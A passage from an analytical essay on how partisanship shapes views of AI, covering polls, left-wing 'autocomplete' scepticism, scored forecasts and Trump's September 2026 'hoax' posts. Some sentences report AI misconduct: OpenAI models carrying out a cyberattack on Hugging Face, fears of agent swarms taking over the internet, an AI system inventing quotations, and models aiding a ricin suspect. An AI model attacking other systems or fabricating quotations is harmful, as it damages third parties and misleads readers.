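The finding about general support for regulation needs some caution because Lundgren and Tallberg estimated the effect of ideology while holding perceived risk constant. If politics influences how risky people think AI is, and perceived risk then influences their view of regulation, their estimate would attribute that effect to perceived risk rather than ideology. Their comparison of preferred designs does not have this problem because it compares left-wing and right-wing respondents directly. However, it pools seven countries, so it could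 hide a division that exists in only one or two of them.

Answers to narrower questions do differ by party. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that supporters of the Green Party in Germany and the Democratic Party in the United States were more likely than other voters to favour four kinds of AI moderation, including measures for safety and against bias. The paper's interpretation is that voters follow their parties' leaders. But people who already worried about online abuse and discrimination may have chosen the Greens or the Democrats for that reason.

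Politicians are divided by party over how AI will affect work. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026 and used a language model to find and classify the 5,317 that dealt with AI and work. The model's classifications closely matched those of human coders on most points. Among speeches with a clear view of AI's effect on work, about nine in ten by the radical left described a threat. Between 80% and 86% of those by liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties described an opportunity, and about a third described a threat, since a speech could do both. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often.

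Radical-right parties' speeches about AI resembled those of the mainstream right and emphasised national competitiveness. This is surprising because earlier research had found that workers whose jobs are exposed to automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties, so these parties might have been expected to campaign against AI. The speeches suggest that politicians fitted AI into arguments they already used, even where their own voters had reason to worry.

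Chueri and Törnberg also found that governing parties were somewhat more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity, after allowing for ideology, country and year. This difference was smaller than the one between left and right. It is still relevant to the United States, where a party that wins the presidency may become more favorable to AI partly because it is now responsible for the economy.

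Evidence from Taiwan suggests that politics had little effect on ordinary citizens' views of AI before it became a prominent issue. In *Understanding public perceptions of revolutionary technology*, Wen and Chen surveyed 502 people there in early 2020. They found that ideology had only a limited effect on how beneficial respondents thought AI was, and that attention to science news and knowledge of AI had more influence. They expected ideology to matter more as the use of AI spread. The respondents came from a university's database and were unusually well educated, so the result may not hold for Taiwan as a whole.

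### Whether voters followed the change of president

Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 and embraced the AI industry. Republicans then viewed AI more favourably than they had under Joe Biden, and Democrats viewed it less favourably. This seems to be the pattern the cue test is meant to detect. Some of the polls are much better evidence for it than others.

The largest changes are the least informative. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report how many people had little or no confidence in two kinds of institution:

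| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The U.S. government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Poll questions about "the U.S. government" referred to Biden's administration in 2024 and Trump's in 2026, so a Democrat who trusted one administration but not the other could change their answer without changing any belief about AI. In a Pew survey from March 2025, Anderson and Bishop found that 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54% trusted the European Union to do so. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and 33% trusted the European Union.

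The answers about companies are more revealing because the companies have largely stayed the same, yet the parties went from level in 2024 to 12 points apart in 2026. The Harris ratings of individual companies suggest that politics is part of the explanation. OpenAI had a 12-point partisan gap in 2026, but Anthropic, which makes similar products, had a gap of only 1 point. Earlier that year, Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. If the technology alone explained the divide, the two companies should have had similar gaps. The comparison is imperfect because far more people know OpenAI's products. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of Americans used ChatGPT and 6% used Anthropic's Claude. The ratings also measure reputation, and someone can dislike a company without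 misjudging what its products can do.

Pew's question about concern is the fairest of these tests, because it mentions neither the government nor companies. Democrats' concern rose by 20 points between 2021 and 2025, but 15 of those points came by 2023, under a Democratic president and around the time ChatGPT appeared. Opposition to Trump cannot explain those 15 points. Republicans' concern fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, which fits the theory that they followed Trump, though some of the fall may have come before the election. Republican politicians also sent mixed signals. In the summer of 2025, 99 senators from both parties voted down a plan to limit the states' power to regulate AI.

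AI systems also became far more capable over the same years, and their makers began to predict large job losses. People heard more about data centres, rising energy costs and misuse of AI. Each of these gave voters reasons to reconsider their views, but they would explain a party divide only if they affected Democrats and Republicans differently, as worries about jobs and the environment apparently did.

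Axios suggests that age is part of the explanation, because young people have become more worried about AI and lean towards the Democrats. The effect is probably small. Between 2023 and 2025, the share who were more concerned than excited rose by 5 points among people under 30 and fell by 7 points among those aged 50 to 64. If the share of under-30s was 10 points higher among Democrats and the share of people aged 50 to 64 was 10 points higher among Republicans, these changes would have moved the party gap by 1.2 points (10% of 5 plus 10% of 7), assuming age had the same effect in both parties. The actual gap moved by 14 points, from a Republican lead of 13 to a Democratic lead of 1.

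Some of the shift may have come from people changing party rather than changing their minds about AI. If voters who liked AI became Republicans between 2023 and 2025, Republican concern would have fallen even if nobody's opinion of AI had changed. Polls that sample different people each time cannot rule this out.

Republicans have also become more opposed to local data centres, despite Trump's enthusiasm for AI. Between Annenberg's two surveys in 2026, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 57% to 69% among Democrats. People can judge a data centre without a politician's help because it brings noise, construction and possibly higher electricity bills to their area. They are more likely to need that help to judge how AI will affect the whole country over ten years.

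All of these surveys predate Trump's claim in mid-September 2026 that AI risk is a hoax, a much clearer cue than his earlier support for the industry. Measuring the effect of such a cue requires interviewing the same people before and after it. Opinions also shift without one. Among people Annenberg interviewed twice, about four months apart and under the same president, the correlation between their two answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64. Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes a project led by Magistro that will survey 2,000 people in each of four rounds over 18 months. Its questions cover whether AI replaces workers and how it affects wages and prices, so it should help show whether beliefs about AI's effects change along with attitudes towards it.

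## The left and the claim that AI is autocomplete or a con

Critics who accuse the left of denying what AI can do mostly mean left-wing writers, academics and editors rather than Democratic voters, who worry about AI at least as much as Republicans do. The journalist Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) made this charge in February in *The left is missing out on AI*, published by the AI newsletter Transformer.

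Kagan-Kans quotes *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*, which had all published some version of the claim that a chatbot only predicts words or rearranges old text. He compares this with an old argument of climate sceptics, that carbon dioxide can't warm the planet much because it makes up just 0.04% of the atmosphere. The figure is right, but carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation that nitrogen and oxygen let through. Likewise, Kagan-Kans argues, saying that a system only predicts the next word doesn't settle how much it has to learn to predict well.

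Later in 2026, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, who considers himself a progressive, took the comparison further in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*. He recalls that climate deniers first said the planet wasn't warming, then that people weren't the cause, then that a remedy would cost too much. He thinks AI sceptics have retreated in the same way, saying first that AI was autocomplete, then that it could mimic but never reason, then that it could pass tests but no serious business used it, and then that businesses used it but the whole thing was a bubble.

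Bregman does not name anyone who held all these positions in turn. Different people made different objections, and someone who has always called AI a bubble hasn't changed their argument. The comparison with climate also fails because the evidence comes from different kinds of sources. Scientists with nothing to sell did most of the work on global warming, and oil companies profited from doubt about it. Much of the evidence about AI comes from the companies that sell it, which make money when people believe that evidence. Someone who trusted the climate scientists and distrusted the AI companies could have been applying the same standard to both.

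### Form and meaning

A scholarly source of the autocomplete view is the work of Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, no matter how much text it is trained on.

Their argument starts from a definition. Let E be the set of expressions in a language and I the set of communicative intents, the things people use language to get across, which concern something outside language. Meaning is then a relation between the two:

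M ⊆ E × I

M is the set of pairs (e, i) in which expression e can evoke intent i. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. A model trained only on text is given a vast number of expressions but none of the intents, so it cannot learn from that data which intent belongs with which expression.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and replies in one islander's place. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander describes a coconut catapult, the octopus, which has never seen a coconut or a rope, can only send back praise of a kind that has worked before. When a bear attacks and she asks how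 to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't help her.

There was also experimental evidence. BERT, a language model from Google, had scored surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. Other researchers added versions of the questions with one part negated, so that BERT could no longer use certain words to guess the answer, and its score fell to chance. Bender and Koller also gave the bear problem to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

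*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the idea its slogan. It describes a language model as a system that strings words together according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". Most of the paper is about harm. It argues that readers are used to language from people who mean something by it, so they read meaning into a model's output even though nobody meant anything. This makes fluent errors easy to believe, and no one is accountable for them.

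In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna criticized the industry, calling AI "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets". Bender (2026) makes a more measured case in an encyclopedia article, *Artificial Intelligence*, where she points out that the term covers protein-folding software, chess programs, transcription and chatbots. Selling these separate tools under one name suggests a single flexible intelligence. She adds that a high score on a finite set of test questions does not establish that a system reasons, unless someone can explain how it gets its answers. These criticisms are compatible with AI being useful, since a product can work even if its seller misdescribes it. Bender accepts that machine learning works for well-defined jobs such as spell-checking.

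### Claims that no result can refute

In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, the programmer and essayist SE Gyges objects that the argument about meaning is true by definition, so no experiment could count against it. If meaning requires a link to something outside language, and the training data contain only language, the conclusion follows whatever the model does.

A passage in Bender and Koller's paper supports the objection. Some programs had learned to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, without paired translations. Bender and Koller concede that if these programs matched ones trained on paired translations, the result would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they suggest it could instead mean that accurate translation does not require understanding. Anyone can likewise argue that medicine, law or mathematics does not require understanding once a model does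 it well.

Philosophers still disagree about what "understand" means, and it is reasonable to define it strictly. But a strict definition doesn't predict what AI will be able to do, and it is a mistake to use it that way. A system that understands nothing in Bender's sense might still find a flaw in a bank's software or do an accountant's work. Kagan-Kans points out that many people who repeat the slogan think they are talking about what AI can do, when they have taken a side in a dispute about the word "meaning".

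The argument also covers fewer systems than it used to. Gyges notes that leading models since GPT-4 have learned from images as well as text, and from feedback on whether the code they write runs. Bender and Koller had accepted that code with unit tests, which state what a program should output for a given input, offers a learner "partial grounding". If defenders limit the argument to models trained on text alone, it no longer covers the leading systems, and if they extend it to all models, some of its own conditions for learning meaning are partly met. But Gyges goes too far in treating almost any feedback as the link to meaning that text alone lacks. A model that has learned which programs pass their tests may still misjudge what a person wants from a program.

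### Scoring the predictions

Left-wing critics and the scholars they rely on also made claims that could be checked against events. In an appendix, Bender and Koller reported that GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals", and argued that no model trained purely on text could. *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* (2023), by the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow, made an early and influential economic claim. *Large Language Muddle*, an n+1 editorial from September 2025, made several other claims and urged writers and teachers to refuse AI. The latest claim in the table comes from *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*, Gita Jackson's reply to Kagan-Kans in Aftermath.

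| Date | Source | Claim | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Bender and Koller | Simple addition in words is beyond "any pure LM" | Wrong |
| 2021 | Bender and colleagues | People will use models to write term papers | Right |
| 2021 | Bender and colleagues | Fluent text will lead people to trust errors | Right |
| 2021 | Bender and colleagues | People may ask models for dangerous knowledge, but the answers will not be credible | Right about the requests, wrong about the answers |
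| December 2023 | Doctorow | "Of course AI is a bubble" | Undecided, with no date given |
| 2025 | Bender and Hanna | "AI is not going to replace your job" but will make it worse | Too vague to score |
| September 2025 | n+1 | Progress is "already slowing" and "will stall" | Wrong about slowing, and no stall so far |
| September 2025 | n+1 | The AI bubble "will burst" | Undecided, with no date given |
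| February 2026 | Aftermath | AI "frequently fails" to count the Rs in "strawberry" | Out of date for the leading models |

The claim about addition was already wrong when Bender and Koller presented it at a conference in July 2020. Two months earlier, OpenAI had described GPT-3, which was trained only on text and could add two-digit numbers almost without error after seeing a few examples. The claim about the coconut problem also turned out to be wrong. Gyges cites a test in which researchers asked an early version of GPT-4, reportedly trained only on text, how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. The model suggested laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid and resting the laptop on top.

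The warnings about misuse have held up much better. n+1 cites estimates that between 50% and 90% of undergraduates have used AI to cheat. Jackson describes a news website that published quotations an AI system had made up. In August 2026, Schneier and Sanders found in *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* that popular models still give confident answers without the evidence to justify them. Even Bregman grants that the training data are biased, that AI uses a staggering amount of energy, and that the web is full of machine-made junk.

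Bender and colleagues' remark about dangerous knowledge is the most instructive entry, because their low opinion of the technology led them to underrate a danger. They expected people to ask models for advice on, say, avoiding tax, but assumed the answers would be useful only as clues to what was in the training data. Bregman reports a study in which ChatGPT outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in their own field. He also cites Indian police, who say a doctor arrested over a plot to use the poison ricin had consulted ChatGPT. Both cases are alarming because models can produce more than plausible nonsense.

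Every clear mistake in the table underestimates AI, which is the pattern the error test predicts for a group with a political reason to play it down. But there are only a few such mistakes, and critics looking for errors found most of them. Bregman also says that Chomsky, Bender and Gebru were all convinced that AI was about to hit a wall, but they did not all forecast this. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* predicts that models will keep growing for as long as size improves performance, and criticises the cost of that growth and the research it displaces.

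### Who else expected a stall

n+1's forecast followed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, which disappointed many people after years of promises. Two weeks later the Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik (2025), in *Say farewell to AI bubble, prepare for the crash*, called the model a bust. The economist Servaas Storm argued in a working paper that AI of this kind had already reached its peak.

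Publications with no particular attachment to the left reached similar conclusions. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* collects examples from *New Scientist*, which reported that progress was slowing, and the *Financial Times*, which asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Gary Marcus, in *Is this the moment when the Generative AI bubble finally deflates?*, based a similar warning on technical doubts he had expressed since GPT-2. A Bank of America survey in October 2025, cited in *Is the AI industry in a bubble?*, found that 54% of fund managers also thought AI stocks were in a bubble, while 38% did not.

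These forecasts had a reasonable starting point. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport explains that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had improved mainly because companies trained bigger models on more text. After GPT-4 that method brought smaller gains, so companies turned to further training of finished models on particular kinds of task. People who saw the gains from the first method shrink mistook this for a slowdown in AI as a whole. Obsolete points out that many also compared GPT-5 with rival models only a few months old, whereas GPT-4 had looked impressive beside much older technology.

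Within weeks of n+1's editorial, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released stronger models. By March 2026, the longest programming task that the best model could complete half the time had more than doubled in length. The forecast was wrong, but it is weak evidence of left-wing bias, because writers with different politics misread the same event at the same time.

Forecasts of a crash are harder to score because most have no deadline. In *AI Bubble 2027*, published in Where's Your Ed At, the industry critic Ed Zitron describes how a crash might happen but declines to give a strict timeline. A crash also would not show that the technology fails. In 2023, Doctorow distinguished bubbles that leave something useful behind from those that leave nothing, and put the dotcom boom in the first group. Bregman makes the same point about Victorian railways, apparently to argue against people like Doctorow.

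### The critics' own figures

Bregman's central statistic is METR's measure of the length of software task that AI can complete. He gives 30 seconds for 2022, 4 minutes for 2023, 40 minutes for 2024 and 6 hours for 2025, and concludes that capabilities are doubling every three months. His own figures show slower growth:

| Period | Growth | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023 | 8 times | 4.0 months |
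| 2023 to 2024 | 10 times | 3.6 months |
| 2024 to 2025 | 9 times | 3.8 months |

Bregman exaggerates the growth rate. Doubling every three months would produce a 4,096-fold increase over three years, while his figures show a 720-fold increase, which is still extraordinary. Growth may have been faster in 2026, but the 12-hour estimate he cites for that year was too imprecise to establish a new rate. He also leaves out that the models fail half the time at tasks of these lengths.

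He makes a smaller error about Anthropic's annualised revenue, which he says rose 44-fold in 15 months. By his own figures, it rose 45-fold in 16 months, from $1 billion in January 2025 to $45 billion in May 2026. Kagan-Kans writes that AI companies' revenues grow five- to tenfold a year. That fits Anthropic in 2025, but OpenAI's annualised revenue a little more than tripled that year, from about $6 billion to just over $20 billion.

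Bregman is right to correct one widely quoted statistic. Sceptics emphasised an MIT report that 95% of companies' AI pilots had produced no measurable return. According to Bregman, the 95% includes the 80% of companies that never ran a pilot. So of every 100 companies, 20 ran a pilot and 5 succeeded, a success rate of 25% rather than 5%. Three in four pilots had still not succeeded within six months.

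People who quoted the 95% figure without checking how the researchers got it would fail the scrutiny test if they demanded better evidence of AI's benefits. n+1 may have done something similar. Its editorial relies on another MIT study, with 54 participants, that linked writing essays with ChatGPT to weaker brain activity and poorer memory of the text. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, the socialist writer Freddie deBoer accuses the other side of the same fault, complaining that otherwise careful writers drop their usual standards of evidence when they predict an AI revolution.

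Kagan-Kans gives one figure that bears directly on politics: in a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 44% of Republican consultants and 28% of Democratic ones used AI for work every day. But this covers a single profession, and the Annenberg survey found almost equal daily use in the two parties among the general public. His evidence for the left's opinion of AI's abilities consists of quotations from four magazines and some social media posts. These show that the autocomplete view is common on the left, but not how common, or whether it is rarer elsewhere. A fair comparison would require taking every article on AI from a set of left-wing and right-wing magazines and having readers rate the claims without knowing their source.

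### Replies from the left

Jackson argues that predicting the next word is simple arithmetic, and that doing it billions of times doesn't change that. This is true of each step but not of the result. Every program consists of simple operations, including the ones that beat chess champions, so the simplicity of the steps doesn't show how well a program plays. The strawberry example is weak for another reason. Language models process text in chunks that are often longer than a letter, which made them bad at spelling questions. The mistake became famous in 2024, and by February 2026 the leading models usually got the answer right.

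Jackson's main argument is about power. Jackson says we should ask who benefits from any technology, and argues that AI mostly enriches the people who sell it, while workers compete with machines or lose their trades. The journalist Brian Merchant, whom Jackson quotes, sees talk of AI's powers as advertising by companies that want to raise money and sell shares to the public. Olivier Jutel's *Left-Bashing in the AI Bubble* (2026) calls the industry a monstrous waste of money and resources, built on monopolising human creative work for venture capitalists and the largest technology firms.

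A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to check a claim, but it cannot prove the claim false. Vaccine makers also profit when people believe in vaccines. Who benefits from AI matters for risk and policy even if AI is not weak, because a system that could do a translator's job would threaten translators more than one that could not.

Merchant, in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, rejects the idea that the left is missing out. He points to campaigns that have stopped data centres, state laws to regulate AI, and the 2023 strikes by actors and screenwriters, which were partly to limit its use. This is a strong answer to the charge that the left has no influence, but it doesn't address the charge that left-wing intellectuals misjudge the technology. Merchant himself is a poor example of someone who misjudges it. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, he said he would not call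 AI useless and that few people dispute its ability to write code.

Employers sometimes replace workers with machines that cannot do the work, though Kagan-Kans finds this claim by critics absurd. Bregman mentions Klarna, a payments company that replaced 700 customer service workers with AI and then hired people again because customers disliked the bot. The activist Kelly Hayes, in *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, asks what happens when a technology can remake the world without working particularly well. Someone can consistently believe that AI is not very capable and that it poses a high risk, if the harm comes from employers' faith in AI rather than from its competence.

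Catherine Bracy, whose organisation TechEquity leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups in California, mostly sides with the critics. In *The Critics are Right*, she says that anyone in her field has to admit that the view that AI is a trick is widespread. She thinks it hardly matters politically whether that view is correct, because AI is already changing society and the left needs a programme for it. That may be true of campaigns over surveillance or working conditions today, but it is less true of planning, because a government that expects AI to stall will prepare for different problems from one that expects it to replace most office workers.

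One exception is Senator Bernie Sanders, the left's best-known politician, who has warned that Congress pays far too little attention to AI. Bracy also names Senator Chris Murphy and the former transport secretary Pete Buttigieg as exceptions. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who wrote a cover story on the risk of human extinction for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, complained in *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism* that the left was not seriously engaging with the subject. Intellectuals kept the autocomplete view while Sanders was warning about AI, which is evidence against the idea that party cues caused that view.

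Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI's future at the University of Cambridge, gave Kagan-Kans a more likely explanation. Researchers who expected rapid progress tended to move to companies, which had the computers they needed, leaving universities with researchers who were more sceptical on average. People on the left tend to trust academics over companies, so they heard mostly from sceptics. This would make their beliefs one-sided even if nobody wanted AI to fail.

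### AI as normal technology

Doubting that an AI revolution is imminent does not require left-wing politics or a theory of meaning. In a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They call it "normal" because they expect its effects to spread over decades and people to stay in control of it, not because they expect the effects to be small.

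Narayanan and Kapoor separate what a model can do from how quickly organisations put it to use. A new method has to become a product, people have to learn to rely on it, and institutions have to reorganise around it. Factories gained little from electric motors at first, because owners put one large motor where the steam engine had been. The big gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned buildings and work around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and other places where errors can do serious harm to adopt AI even more slowly.

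People on the other side of the argument accept some of this. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk attacks sceptics much as Kagan-Kans does, but attributes AI's small effect on medicine to strict regulation and doctors' interest in protecting their jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor have also been careful about the technical evidence. In December 2024 they and Benedikt Ströbl published an essay examining the claim that AI progress was slowing, which the programmer Simon Willison (2024) called the most insightful he had read on AI in a long time.

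Unlike the claim about meaning, Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be proved wrong if AI took over most office work within a few years. Impressive results in mathematics do not refute it, because a proof does not depend on adoption by institutions such as hospitals or courts. The greatest challenge to their view comes from AI research, because the companies that build AI can use each new model immediately, without waiting for regulators or cautious customers. Progress there could therefore avoid the delays that slow the rest of the economy. METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast as before is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

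The phrase soon lost this precision in popular use. In *GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf quotes a summary of the reaction to GPT-5 as "A.I. as normal technology (derogatory)", where the phrase means only that a product disappointed people.

### Whether cryptocurrency justified the doubts

The left-wing policy analyst Matt Bruenig does not think AI is autocomplete, but he told Kagan-Kans that others might because technology companies seemed fixated on cryptocurrencies in the decade before chatbots. He considers cryptocurrencies useless for producing anything. In *The AI Backlash is to be Expected*, the programmer Stephen Diehl also attributes left-wing hostility to distrust that the industry had earned. People who had heard that digital tokens and virtual worlds would change everything had good reason to doubt the next such promise.

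How much to discount the industry's claims about AI depends on which of its earlier products AI is compared with. The same industry had also produced search engines and smartphones, so a person who thought only of cryptocurrency was choosing the example that suited them. A low starting estimate was still defensible in 2022. Suppose Ben gave AI a 10% chance of becoming good at ordinary office work, and thought companies were only 1.125 times as likely to announce a breakthrough when it was real as when it was not. Three company announcements would then raise his estimate to only about 14%.

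He could also try the system himself. Suppose he gives it a task from his own job that a capable system would pass 90% of the time and a useless one 10% of the time. A pass now has a likelihood ratio of 9, so it raises his belief that the system is capable from 10% to 50%. A second pass, on a different kind of task, raises it to 90%. His distrust of the company gives him no reason to discount these results, because he ran the tests himself.

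In 2023, the memory of cryptocurrency stopped being a good reason to doubt AI's ability to do everyday writing and simple programming, because anyone could test GPT-4 on work they knew. For advanced mathematics, that point came around July 2025, when the International Mathematical Olympiad's graders confirmed that a Google system had reached gold-medal standard. Some critics never tested AI themselves. Mounk cites Jia Tolentino, who denounced AI in *The New Yorker* and said in the same essay that she had never used ChatGPT. A person may refuse to use a product on principle, but refusing gives them no new evidence about what it can do.

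Distrust remains reasonable where only the companies can see the evidence. Outsiders cannot inspect most of a company's accounts or test its unreleased models. When an executive predicts that AI will soon build its own successors, a sceptic who remembers the hype about cryptocurrency may fairly ask for independent proof.

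## The American right and President Trump's claim that AI risk is a hoax

On 14 September 2026 President Trump wrote on social media that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a hoax. Party leaders seldom take such a clear position on a factual question about AI. Republicans had become less worried about AI since 2023 and Democrats more worried, but the earlier polls could not show whether Republicans were following Trump. His posts allowed a better test, because several pollsters happened to be asking Americans about AI that month. Republicans had by then been arguing among themselves over AI for more than a year.

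### What each faction expected of AI

The administration wanted to build AI fast and stay ahead of China. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He also said AI would make people more productive but would "never replace human beings". The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance". On this view, AI would be powerful enough to remake industry and science but would not put the administration's own voters out of work. Earlier machines raised output without causing lasting mass unemployment, which gives this view some support. It also suits a government that wants rapid development.

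The populists expected AI to destroy jobs. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and now a podcast host, told Axios in May 2025 that entry-level office jobs for people under 30 were "going to be eviscerated". In November, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri said that AI was "already replacing American workers" and could push unemployment to 10–20%. Both men also feared the power that AI would give a few companies and their owners. Bannon signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

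Hawley's range for unemployment matches one that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had given a few months earlier. So people who distrust technology companies on most subjects were repeating a company's forecast when it supported their case. They could reply that an executive who warns about his own product is more credible than one who praises it.

Religious conservatives' moral objections to AI rested on very different estimates of its power. In May 2025 two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to Trump in favour of AI tools that help cure diseases but against "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Their objection assumes AI may surpass people. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative think tank concerned with marriage and family life, ran its first survey on AI in 2024, asking 2,000 adults under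 40 about romance with AI. A chatbot doesn't need superhuman intelligence to replace a romantic partner, so someone can object to it without any view of what AI will do in ten years.

The factions fought hardest over pre-emption, a federal measure to stop the states from regulating AI. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the same institute, write that Republican leaders twice failed to attach pre-emption to other bills. Trump then signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) describes similar fights with Republicans in the states. The administration told Republicans in Utah that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill, and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, tried and failed to pass an AI "bill of rights" over Trump's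 objections to state laws. Dean Ball, the AI Action Plan's lead author, told Politico that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the idea that no regulation is best.

Trump's voters were divided too. In Politico's poll that May, those who identified with his MAGA ("Make America Great Again") movement split 42% to 42% between safety and speed, while 54% of his other voters chose safety.

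Unlike the left-wing writers who called AI autocomplete, the leading figures in these factions mostly assumed that AI was or would become powerful. They disagreed about who would control it and who would lose out because of it.

### The posts of 14 September

Trump was answering the heads of AI companies. In July, OpenAI's models had carried out a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet. That weekend Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that a slower pace would be worth the downsides.

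ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that Trump replied on the Monday by calling the danger a "HOAX". He said that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China, and that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) notes that he also accused Democrats of stoking the panic and classed it with climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments. Republicans who knew nothing about AI could infer from these comparisons which side to take.

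The posts combined a belief about risk (AI will not take over), a policy position (no new regulation) and an accusation of bad faith. A supporter could accept any of these without the others. Trump weakened the first when he added that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, which implies that AI can be harmful.

He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". This weakens his case, because executives have little reason to invent a danger if the remedy would ruin them. Their warning should therefore count as stronger evidence.

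Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, offered a better argument in Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). He suspected "rent-seeking", in which large companies ask for rules that keep out competitors. Senator Rick Scott of Florida said businesses often asked him for regulation for this reason when he was governor. Established firms do sometimes gain from regulation, so this is a fair reason to discount what they say. Cruz's argument is close to the left-wing view that talk of AI's powers is advertising. It also contradicts Trump, because the same rules can hardly both bankrupt the leading companies and protect their dominance.

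On the day of the posts, Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during an on-stage interview in Los Angeles, and the two agreed that there was too much alarm about AI. Nvidia sells chips for data centres and would lose business if AI development slowed. Trump fails the scrutiny test because he treated a commercial interest as a reason to doubt Amodei and Altman but not Huang.

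### Republican lawmakers respond

More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took AI risk seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). "It's not a hoax," said Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana spoke of "The Terminator risk", meaning that AI might become something like an independent species that doesn't share human values. Representatives Ralph Norman and Jeff Van Drew, who usually stay close to Trump, also disagreed with him. Hawley and Representative Nick Langworthy argued that Congress had a legitimate role in regulating AI. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had already introduced a bill for a federal programme to evaluate advanced systems.

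The dozen who objected are a small share of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress, and some of their objections were about politics rather than AI. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota, for example, called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America", which is a judgement about voters and doesn't address whether Trump is right.

House Speaker Mike Johnson defended Trump by narrowing the claim, saying the hoax was the idea that everyone would be dead in ten years. But the warning that had caused the most alarm the week before came from an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of extinction within a decade at roughly 10%, so Johnson was rejecting a stronger claim than the researcher had made. Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina took a middle position. He wondered whether AI companies were creating demand for their own security products and saw no need to slow down, but he wanted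 their engineers to concentrate on safety.

Republican voters therefore received conflicting cues. Trump tried to make the danger of AI a party issue, as nuclear power had become, but some in his party did not follow him. This complicates the cue test, because if Republican voters did not change their views, they might have been judging for themselves or following Hawley and Tillis instead of Trump.

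### The polls in order of date

Only interviews held after the posts can show whether they had an effect. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) came out on 14 September, so its 1,000 respondents answered before the posts. The New York Times and Siena College published a survey of 1,503 likely voters the next day, so at most a few of its interviews came after the posts. *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) reports that survey's results on data centres by party. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll published on 16 September, whose interviews may have been held before or after the posts.

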